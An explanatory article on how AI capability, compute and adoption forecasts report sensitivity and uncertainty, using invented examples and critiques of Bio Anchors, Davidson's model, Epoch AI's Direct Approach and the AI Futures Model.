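# Reporting sensitivity and joint scenarios in forecasts of AI capability, compute and adoption

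## The parts of an AI forecast and the ways to show what it depends on

Research institutes, AI companies, governments and economists publish forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), such as when AI systems will reach some level of ability, how much computing power developers will have by a given year, and how far businesses will have adopted the technology. To produce most of these numbers, the forecaster chooses a few inputs, typically including some like the growth of spending on chips, gives each a value or a range, and calculates a date or a quantity from them. Nobody knows the inputs well, and changing one can move the answer by years, sometimes by decades.

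An uncertainty analysis measures how widely a result could vary, given the uncertainty in its inputs. A sensitivity analysis shows how much of that variation comes from each input. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues found in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) that modellers in many fields confuse the two, and that economists often write "sensitivity analysis" when they mean an uncertainty analysis.

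The most common kind of sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their central values. It is easy to do and read, but it gives misleading results when inputs move together, and the two main inputs in AI have risen together for years.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to train, test or run AI systems. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one addition or multiplication. Because compute grows by multiplication, forecasters often state its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A hundredfold rise is two orders of magnitude, and a roughly 3.2-fold rise is half of one.

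According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models (the most advanced of their day) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A forecaster could call either one "compute growth", but over ten years the two rates would lead to results that differ by a factor of about a thousand, so the choice between them matters a good deal.

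Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable system. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed to reach the same level, algorithmic progress was threefold. The name is a little misleading because better training data also counts, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data may account for most of the gain. The essay collects estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own guess is 10 times, with an 80% interval (a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value) of 2 to 50 times. That is 0.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, a far wider range than anyone would give for the past growth of training compute.

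The estimates scatter because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers infer it from models whose training compute, capability and release date they know, and companies often keep the compute secret. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set about it with a simple equation:

C = k · ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability score, F its training compute, and b the quality of its algorithms and data. Compute and algorithms have improved together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. The researchers therefore estimated the slope k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds, within families of models that share one training recipe and differ only in compute. They had enough data for three families, all Meta's Llama models, and averaged the slopes to get k = 0.168. They then subtracted compute's contribution from the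 scores of frontier models and found that the remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using a single family's slope instead of the average gives factors from 1 to 50.

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times in computing power per dollar, 2.5 times in investment and 3 times in algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. It warns that the uncertainties of the factors also compound. Multiplying growth factors is the same as adding their orders of magnitude. This calculation assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale, which is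 doubtful because some methods help mainly in large training runs.

### From effective compute to capability and use

Most people care less about effective compute than about what the systems can do, but capability has no agreed unit. Ho and colleagues fitted a score to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, which makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if nobody ran both on the same test. Epoch AI keeps a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that frontier scores on the index have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) came out. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

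Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, the evaluation group that devised the measure, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction (METR, 2026). Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software (METR, 2026), so a forecast stated in time horizons applies to a particular set of tasks.

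Developers track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own test data, and less than 0.8 for its recent models. Loss is steady enough to track over many years, and researchers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which skills would appear at which loss.

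These records also raise a doubt about extrapolation, because the trend a forecaster projects depends on the years it is taken from. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. The choice of years is therefore an input to the forecast, though forecasters seldom list it.

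Adoption, the extent to which people and firms use AI, comes last and follows capability only loosely. METR gives reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI take over all jobs: its tasks are mostly software work, they suit a newcomer who knows nothing about the firm, and they have clear success criteria, which most jobs lack. Price also matters. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a model of given ability about threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues add hardware gains and estimate that the cost falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Better chips and algorithms make systems both more capable and cheaper, so an adoption forecast that treats capability and price as separate uncertainties misses their shared causes.

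A full forecast covers all of these parts in order, though many forecasts stop partway. Spending and chips determine compute, compute and algorithms determine effective compute, an assumed relation converts effective compute into capability, and capability and price help determine adoption.

### An invented milestone, with one input changed at a time

An invented example makes the reporting formats easier to compare. Suppose that some milestone needs 4 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Compute grows by c orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic progress adds a. The waiting time in years is then

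T = 4 / (c + a)

The forecaster's central value is 0.5 for both c and a, which gives a wait of 4 years. That is close to the overall pace Genewein and colleagues assume. The forecaster's 80% interval for each input is 0.2 to 0.8, with a 10% chance that the value is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher.

For a one-at-a-time analysis the forecaster sets c to 0.2, keeps a at 0.5, and gets 4/0.7, or 5.7 years. With c at 0.8 the wait is 4/1.3, or 3.1 years. The same steps for a give the same numbers, because the formula treats the inputs alike. A tornado chart shows the results as horizontal bars, one for each input, with the widest at the top. With many inputs the stack narrows downwards like a funnel, hence the name. Here there are only two bars, of equal length:

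```
Waiting time, years       3         4         5         6
Compute growth (c)         ▓▓▓▓▓▓▓▓▓|░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░
Algorithmic progress (a)   ▓▓▓▓▓▓▓▓▓|░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░

▓ input at 0.8     ░ input at 0.2     | both inputs at 0.5
```

Each bar extends further to the right than to the left. Slow growth in one input adds 1.7 years to the wait, while fast growth removes only 0.9, because the growth rates are in the denominator. Readers can see this asymmetry at a glance, but the bars end at 5.7 years, and the chart doesn't show that much longer waits are possible.

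### Two inputs changed together

A two-way table gives the result for every combination of a few values of two inputs:

| Waiting time in years | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| c = 0.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| c = 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The tornado chart uses only the middle row and the middle column. The corners show what happens when both inputs change together. The wait is 10 years when both are low and 2.5 years when both are high. When one is high and the other low, the wait is 4 years, the same as in the central case, although the conditions that produce it are very different.

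Adding up the effects of the single changes underestimates the wait when both inputs are low. Each low input alone adds 1.7 years, which suggests a wait of 7.4 years, but the formula gives 10. A fall in algorithmic progress from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 0.9 years when compute grows fast, 1.7 years when it grows at the central rate and 4.3 years when it grows slowly. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. It comes from the formula and would be there even if the two inputs were unrelated in the real world.

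Two uncertain inputs are dependent when they tend to be high or low together, or to move in opposite directions, so that learning about one also tells you something about the other. The table cannot show dependence because its cells carry no probabilities. Its corner cell reads ten years however likely that outcome is. Tables also grow quickly as inputs are added, and ten inputs at three values each would need 59,049 cells.

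### Monte Carlo simulation, and what correlation does to the answer

Forecasters usually use Monte Carlo simulation to attach probabilities to their results. They give each input a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If 10,000 results are sorted from smallest to largest, the 5,000th is the median, and the 1,000th and 9,000th are the ends of the 80% interval.

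The draws must reflect any dependence between the inputs. The usual measure is the correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 (the inputs move in exactly opposite directions) to 1 (they move exactly together). Suppose c and a are jointly normal, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.234, which fits the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. A short formula can then replace the simulation. The sum c + a is also normal, with a mean of 1 and an 80% interval of 1 ± 0.3 · √(2(1 + ρ)). Dividing 4 by each end of this interval gives the interval for the wait.

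| Correlation of c and a | Single-change bars | Median wait | 80% interval | Chance of 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 3.1 to 5.7 | 4 | 3.2 to 5.2 | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 3.1 to 5.7 | 4 | 2.8 to 6.9 | 3.5% |
| 0.7 | 3.1 to 5.7 | 4 | 2.6 to 9.0 | 8% |
| 1 | 3.1 to 5.7 | 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 10% |

The tornado chart and the median are the same in all four cases, but the top of the interval nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A forecaster who published only the chart and the median would have told readers nothing about the correlation. The bars match the 80% interval only when the correlation is −0.5. They are too short at higher correlations and too long at lower ones.

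Dependence between c and a changes the probabilities of extreme outcomes most. In the slow corner of the two-way table, both fall at or below their 10th percentile. The chance of this is 1% (10% of 10%) if c and a are independent, and 10% if they always fall at the same percentile.

A forecaster may have reason to choose a row with a positive or a negative correlation. Much of the money that buys chips also pays for researchers and experiments, so an investment slump would probably slow both inputs, which argues for a positive correlation. The available evidence can argue for a negative one. Suppose a forecaster knows fairly well how fast capability has grown but has to guess how much compute went into it, as outsiders often must. If they overestimate compute growth, they underestimate algorithmic progress. These errors cancel in the sum, so the forecaster knows the growth of effective compute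 better than the growth of either part. Simulating the inputs as independent doesn't settle the question, because it assumes the correlation is zero.

A normal distribution has no lower bound, so in a few of the example's draws effective compute shrinks and the milestone never arrives. The intervals above treat the wait in those draws as infinite. Such draws make up 0.1% of the total when the correlation is 0 and 1.6% when it is 1.

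### Variance shares, and what goes wrong with them

Simulation gives the spread of the result. It does not by itself divide the spread among the inputs, and the standard tool for that is the variance share, or Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

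It is the average fraction by which the variance of the result would fall if we learned the true value of X. The total index is the average fraction that would remain if we learned the true value of every input except X. When inputs are independent, any gap between the two indices comes from interactions.

In the example, these shares make sense for c + a, the yearly growth of effective compute, but they do not exist for the waiting time. Under a normal distribution, c + a can fall arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the wait arbitrarily long, and these rare draws make the variance infinite. A simulation of 10,000 runs would still produce a figure, but the next 10,000 would produce a very different one. Percentiles do not have this problem, which is a good reason to use them to report waiting times.

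For c + a with independent inputs, each input has a first-order index of 50% and a total index of 50%, so each type of index adds up to 100%. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives exact formulas for a sum of two correlated normal inputs. When the inputs have equal spreads and correlation ρ, the formulas reduce to (1 + ρ)/2 for the first-order index and (1 − ρ)/2 for the total index. With a correlation of 0.7, the first-order indices are 85% each and add up to 170% of the variance, while the total indices are 15% each and add up to 30%.

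Both sets are correct. Learning c removes 85% of the variance because it also reveals a good deal about a. Once we know a, only 15% is left for c to explain. The two inputs share much of their variation, and the indices provide no rule for dividing it between them. At a correlation of −0.7 the values swap, with first-order shares of 15% and total indices of 85%.

Shapley effects give a rule for dividing the variance among the inputs. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture according to what each partner adds. An input's Shapley effect is the share of the variance it explains beyond what the inputs before it explain, averaged over all possible orders of the inputs. With two inputs, this is the average of the first-order and total indices. For c it is (85% + 15%)/2, or 50%, and it is the same for a. Shapley effects are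 never negative and always add up to 100%, however the inputs depend on one another.

If algorithmic progress had twice the standard deviation of compute growth and the two were independent, Iooss and Prieur's formulas would attribute 20% of the variance to compute and 80% to algorithms. At a correlation of 0.7, the Shapley effects would be 40% and 60%. At a correlation of 1, they would be equal, because perfectly correlated inputs count as one input for this purpose.

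Iooss and Prieur show that a quantity the model does not use can have a positive Shapley effect only because it is correlated with one of the model's inputs. In their simplest case, the effect is half the square of the correlation, or about 25% when the correlation is 0.7. A large Shapley effect therefore does not mean that changing an input would change the result. It also does not settle which input to study first, because it combines the individual, shared and interaction parts into one number.

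### The quarrel over one-at-a-time analysis

Saltelli and colleagues argue against the general practice of moving one input at a time, mainly on geometrical grounds. Think of the range of each input as one side of a box. With two inputs the box is a square, and single changes reach the middle of each side but never the corners, where the example has its waits of 10 and 2.5 years. With three inputs the box is a cube, and all the points that single changes reach lie within a ball that just touches its faces. That ball fills about half the cube, but with ten inputs the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the box. Single changes miss every combination outside the ball, and inside it they reach only the points on a few straight lines.

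The figure measures volume, not probability. If ten inputs are independent, the chance that all of them fall at or below their 10th percentile is one in ten billion, so a forecaster loses little by ignoring that corner. The argument is stronger for ordinary cases. A single-change run holds nine inputs at their central values, but the chance that nine independent inputs all land in the middle fifth of their distributions is about one in two million. In real outcomes, most inputs are away from their central values at the same time. If the inputs interact, the result can then differ a lot from anything in the tornado chart, and if they are positively correlated, the corners are no longer negligible.

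Saltelli and colleagues consider one-at-a-time analysis adequate only for linear models, where each input adds a fixed amount per unit and a single change therefore has the same effect everywhere. Linearity rules out interactions between inputs, but one-at-a-time analysis still misses any dependence between them. For the linear model c + a, the single-change bars run from 0.7 to 1.3 at every correlation, but the 80% interval is 0.77 to 1.23 at a correlation of −0.7 and 0.4 to 1.6 at a correlation of 1.

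One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis is still common. In a review of 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, Saltelli and colleagues found that 34% used it and 41% used a global method, which moves inputs together. The rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. Only about 7% of the models were definitely linear. Papers in medicine and economics often paired a Monte Carlo simulation of the overall uncertainty with a tornado chart of the individual inputs, a practice the reviewers disapprove of. The pairing does at least give readers an interval that reflects the overall uncertainty, though the ranking of the inputs can still be wrong.

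Some of the reasons Saltelli and colleagues give for the habit of varying one input at a time are unflattering. Models crash less often when only one input changes, and a full simulation may produce a range so wide that the client would prefer not to see it. They also give a good reason, which is that any change in the result must come from the input that was changed. This makes the result easier to follow than a variance share. The method also needs only 21 runs for ten inputs, and it lets a reader who disagrees with one assumption see roughly how much that matters to the result. It seems worth keeping as a first look, provided that nobody mistakes the longest bar for the range of outcomes, which is easy to do.

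### Correlated distributions, joint scenarios and conditional forecasts

A forecaster can use several methods to show inputs changing together, and these methods are easy to confuse because they may all start from the same pair of numbers.

A correlated distribution assigns a probability to every combination of c and a. The table above comes from four such distributions, one for each correlation. A correlated distribution gives an interval for the result, but it requires a value for the correlation, which in AI forecasting is usually a judgement.

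A joint scenario is a single set of values chosen because they could occur together. "Investors lose patience, chip orders and research budgets both shrink, and c and a are each 0.2" is a joint scenario, and its result is 10 years. The story explains why the values belong together, which a correlation of 0.7 does not. The scenario has no probability unless the forecaster adds one, and that probability depends heavily on how the two inputs are correlated. Growth at least this slow in both has a 10% chance if they move in lockstep, 1% if they are independent, and less than 0.1% if their correlation is −0.7.

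A conditional forecast gives the expected result if a stated condition holds, and lets everything else adjust to that condition. Suppose the condition is that compute growth is 0.2. If the inputs are independent, the best guess for a is still 0.5 and the median wait is 5.7 years, the same value as the end of the bar in the tornado chart. If their correlation is 0.7, slow compute growth is evidence of slow algorithmic progress, so the best guess for a drops to 0.29 and the median wait rises to 8.2 years. If the correlation is −0.7, the best guess for a rises to 0.71 and the median wait falls to 4.4 years. A tornado bar can therefore be read as a conditional forecast only when the inputs are independent.

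The figure of 8.2 years applies only to someone who observes slow compute growth and draws conclusions from it. A government considering a cap on compute needs to know how the cap would affect algorithmic progress. That depends on whether compute and algorithmic progress have moved together because one drives the other or because the same money paid for both.

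## Biological anchors: an old forecast checked against its inputs

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built one of the first detailed forecasts from these parts and released it with the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). The forecast, usually called "Bio Anchors", gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is too early to check that date, but Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), considers it no longer plausible and puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The growth rates behind the date are easier to judge because there are now several years of data on them.

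### How Cotra arrived at 2050

Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough compute to train a transformative model, and first estimated how much compute that would take with 2020 methods. No such model existed, so Cotra used the human brain as a reference point and derived several estimates, called "anchors". According to Epoch AI's summary, the lowest was about 10^28 FLOP, based on the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. The highest was about 10^41 FLOP, based on the computation performed by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. The anchors in between were based on artificial neural networks with the brain's processing power. Cotra weighted the anchors and assigned a 10% probability to all of them being too low. The resulting distribution of compute requirements spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude.

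Three growth inputs then determined what developers could afford. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Comparing affordable compute with the distribution of requirements gave an 8% chance that developers could afford enough before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded.

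A rough version of the calculation is short. A doubling time of D years is a yearly growth factor of 2^(1/D), so the three inputs come to about 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3. Their product is 2.4, or 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Alexander puts the distance from the models of 2020 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. At Cotra's pace that takes 31 years and ends in 2051. (The real model starts faster and slows down later.)

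Readers could change every input in a spreadsheet, including the weights of the anchors, and could look up other people's forecasts for some inputs. Cotra warned that many inputs were not yet "pinned down well", but the published probabilities reflected almost none of the uncertainty about growth. Barnett pointed out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) that the three growth inputs were single values, so all the spread in the result came from the compute requirement. Cotra also ran a sensitivity analysis with a set of conservative assumptions, but reported it separately, so it did not widen the main distribution.

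### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's approach and added the automation of AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson split hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated the increase in effective compute needed to go from an AI that can do 20% of them to one that can do all of them. His central guess was four orders of magnitude, plus another two to go from 1% to 20%. As AI systems take over tasks, they speed up the research that produces their successors. Alexander reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

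A website let readers change the compute requirement, the size of the gap, the growth of chip spending, the share of chips used for training, and the growth and returns of software research. Some inputs do move together in this model. When AI can do about a fifth of AI research, investors "wake up" and put more money into hardware and software at the same time, and automation speeds up both from then on. But Davidson set the growth rates for the years before that point separately by hand, and those are the years we can now check.

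### The growth rates against later measurements

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with figures that Epoch AI had since gathered. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra. The table converts Cotra's doubling times into yearly factors, and its last column shows how large the gap between Cotra's factor and the measured one becomes over ten years.

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra (from 2025) | Davidson | Later measurements | Gap with Cotra after ten years |
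|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 300-fold |
| Computing per dollar | 1.3 | barely above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 | 1.3- to 7-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 | 4,300-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 2.5 | 10.7 to 12 | 3 to 9 million-fold |

The largest yearly gap, for algorithms, is only a factor of 2.3, but all the inputs were too low, so the gaps multiply within each year and again from year to year. Over ten years, Cotra's rates add nearly 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, while the measured rates add more than 10. Even an input that is only a sixth too low puts the forecast off by a factor of 6 after a decade, and three such inputs put it off by more than 200. If one of the inputs had been too high instead, much of the error would have cancelled.

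Alexander gives both forecasters good marks for spending and hardware prices. Cotra's hardware forecast deserves them, but the accuracy of her spending forecast depends on the period. Cotra thought a training run costing at least $20 million was likely by the end of 2020 and expected one costing $1 billion in 2025. That implies growth of between two- and threefold a year, which is close to what happened. The slower rate in the table was for the years after 2025, and so far there is no sign of that slowdown. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although those figures cover all of each company's compute, not just its largest training run.

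Neither model had an input for the length of training runs, although developers can get more compute from the same chips by running them for longer. Alexander calls the omission a reasonable simplification. It hardly matters in Cotra's model, because the spending input is the cost of a run and a longer run costs more.

The largest error was in algorithmic progress, the input Cotra said she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019, in which the compute needed to match the 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered the rate because she reasoned that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as transformative AI. This was sensible, but later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task,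 and is slower on easy tasks, which matching a 2012 image classifier had become.

The rough calculation suggests that correcting algorithmic progress alone would not have brought the forecast very close to today's, though Alexander thinks it would have. With algorithmic progress at 3 and Cotra's values for everything else, twelve orders of magnitude take 16 years, which gives 2036. Correcting only spending and hardware gives 2037. The date reaches 2031 only when all three are corrected. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about half of the shortfall and spending for about a third.

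### Davidson's model with new inputs

Crox also reran Davidson's model. With its original settings, the model forecast that AI could do all the work in the economy by about 2040. Substituting only the measured growth rates moved this to late 2034. Crox then changed the starting point, judging that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, this implied that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP rather than 10^36. Changing only the starting point gave 2032, and making both changes gave late 2028. Together, the changes save less time than the sum of their separate savings, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

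Alexander reports the outcome as 2030 and credits Epoch AI's numbers. At least half of the shift, however, came from Crox's judgement of what AI could already do, which is much harder to measure than chip spending. The figure of 2030 is the mean of three joint scenarios that Crox worked out separately:

- In the fast one, the AI of 2024 can do 10% of research tasks, the gap from 1% to 100% is 4.5 orders of magnitude and growth never slows. Full automation comes by the end of 2026.
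- The central one has 2.5%, a gap of 6 and a modest slowdown, and ends in 2027 or 2028.
- The slow one has 1%, a gap of 8 and a severe slowdown, and ends around 2035.

The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, so their mean carries little information. The fast scenario already looks too fast, since Epoch AI found in November 2026 that none of six models could do Epoch's own work to the standard it expects of employees.

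### Were the ranges too narrow, or did nobody combine them?

Cotra's date may have been late because the growth inputs had no ranges, or ranges that were too narrow. Or the ranges may have been wide enough, but no one moved all the inputs together.

A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute provides a test of the second explanation. The institute asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, about several of Cotra's inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model all at once. The median answers, which had computing prices halving every 4.1 years and spending doubling only every 8.4 years, gave a median date of about 2090. Hadshar then set every input to the fast end of the superforecasters' ranges, which gave about 2065, and to the slow end, which gave a date after 2100.

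The post treats these two runs as equivalent to a 90% interval, which would be right only if the inputs were perfectly correlated. If the answers to the three underlying questions were independent, the chance of all three being in their fastest 5% would be one in 8,000. This was therefore a very generous way to combine the ranges, yet the fast run still gave a date about 35 years later than Crox's 2030. The main reason is spending. Even at the fast end, the superforecasters had it growing by 11% a year, or doubling every 6.7 years, while actual spending was more than doubling every year. That growth rate was outside their range, so no method of combining the ranges could have corrected the error.

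Cotra's evidence on algorithms had the same problem. The fastest rate in the studies she cited was a halving of the compute required every 13 months, or a 1.9-fold improvement a year. Using 1.9 instead of 1.3 brings the rough date forward from 2051 to 2042, which is only part of the correction needed. To include the measured value of 3, Cotra would have needed a range extending well beyond any published rate, and she would have had to justify it by how little evidence there was.

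Narrow ranges therefore explain most of the forecast's error, but changing inputs one at a time would have hidden part of it even if the ranges had been wide enough. A reader who tried the right value for algorithms, restored the original, and then tried the right values for spending and hardware would have seen 2036 and 2037, but not the 2031 that results from changing all three together.

Marius Hobbhahn, now at the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained in 2022 that Cotra used single values for her core variables when she should have used distributions. Alexander suggests that with distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. I'm less sure it could have with ranges drawn from the same evidence, because a variance share depends on the range the forecaster supplies. An input with a narrow range gets a small share however wrong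 its central value is. Some critics also focused on the wrong input. Barnett wanted wider uncertainty too, but expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra did and concluded that the date should move later. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist came closer by complaining that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs, though the main target was the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

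### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's interactive "Direct Approach" model, from 2023, used ranges for its growth inputs and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing every input independently. The published median for transformative AI was 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084.

The ranges themselves were unstable. Epoch AI first put yearly growth in training spending at 34% to 91%, with 80% confidence. In October 2023 it changed this to 146% to 246%, which lies entirely above the first range. It had changed only the choice of data, using the trend for all significant training runs instead of the trend for the very largest.

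The model replaces Cotra's brain comparisons with a test in which a judge reads a text and tries to work out whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains to tell, the AI can write science as well as a person can, and Epoch AI counts it as transformative. Two inputs set the test's difficulty. The threshold is the length of text over which the AI must pass as human, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The slowdown factor is how many times more text a human judge needs than a statistically perfect one. Epoch AI polled its own staff for both inputs and for three of the growth inputs.

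Convergence Analysis, in *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), changed these two inputs one at a time, starting from a version of the model with a median of 2033:

| Change | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2039 |
| Threshold ten times higher | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |

Changes that moved the median earlier never brought it below 2025, because the model took into account that the largest training runs so far, at about 10^25 FLOP, had not produced transformative AI. This floor explains much of why the date could move further later than earlier, so that asymmetry does not by itself show that the model mostly errs towards being too early.

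The dates move so far because of the scaling law, the fitted equation relating a model's loss to its size and training data. Each token gives a perfect judge evidence equal to the model's excess loss, the part of its loss that further training could remove. To fool the judge for ten times as long, the model must cut its excess loss to a tenth. With the exponents Epoch AI used, excess loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15, so a tenfold cut takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. Epoch AI's later adjustment, which moves the requirements closer to 10^25, reduces that increase to between 4 and 5 orders of magnitude.

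The compute requirement depends only on the threshold divided by the slowdown factor. If the threshold is ten times too low and the slowdown factor ten times too high, correcting both raises the required compute by twice as many orders of magnitude as correcting either one alone. Convergence Analysis did not test that combination.

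## The AI Futures Model and a simpler version: finding the inputs that matter

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. It bases the compute requirement for transformative AI on a trend in test results, whereas Cotra based it on the brain and Epoch AI based it on an imagined test with a judge. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for this milestone was late 2030. Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032, mainly because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

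### From time horizon to a date

The model relates METR's time horizons to effective compute, which shows how much more effective compute each doubling of the horizon has needed, and extends that relation into the future. The forecaster then guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland's median guess is about 125 years of human work. The effective compute that corresponds to the guessed horizon is the requirement for an Automated Coder.

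The rest of the model calculates when a leading company will have that much. The forecaster supplies one path for the company's compute and another for its human workforce. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks done by AI rises along an S-shaped curve. Human and AI coders use part of the company's compute to run experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much they learn from each one. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute and complete a feedback loop like Davidson's. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows the loop.

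### Does each doubling get easier?

The requirement depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. The model has an input for this, the doubling difficulty growth factor, or d. If the first doubling takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the second takes dτ, the third d²τ, and n doublings take

τ · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute growth, so n doublings take nτ. If d is below 1, each doubling takes less growth than the one before, and the total stays below τ/(1 − d) for any number of doublings. Lifland's median for d is 0.92, so the horizon becomes infinite after effective compute has grown by 12.5 times as many orders of magnitude as the first doubling took.

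In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing d alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Even later dates are possible because the model accepts values of d above 1. Users also get different dates from the same value of d. At d = 1, Kokotajlo's other settings gave 2034 when the model came out and 2035 in a later comment, while a commenter who tried d = 1 on the public website got 2042.

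A made-up example shows why the other settings matter so much at d = 1. Suppose AI can now do half-hour tasks, the first doubling of that time horizon takes five months, and effective compute grows at a steady pace with no help from automation. The table shows how long it would take to reach an Automated Coder under three guesses at the horizon it needs, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Horizon needed | d = 0.92 | d = 0.96 | d = 1 |
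|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (10 doublings) | 2.9 years | 3.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 260 years (20 doublings) | 4.2 years | 5.8 years | 8.3 years |
| 270,000 years (30 doublings) | 4.8 years | 7.4 years | 12.5 years |

If two forecasters' guesses at the horizon differ by a factor of a million, their forecasts are less than two years apart when d is 0.92 and more than eight years apart when d is 1. The horizon and d therefore interact strongly, like the inputs in the earlier two-way table.

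Kokotajlo's own trials, which the AI Futures Project published with the model, show d interacting with a different input. Setting d to 1 moved the date five years later, to 2034. Keeping d at 1 but using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, moved the date four years earlier, to 2030. The faster doubling time couldn't have moved the date nearly as much at Kokotajlo's usual value of d, because the date at that value was only three or four years away.

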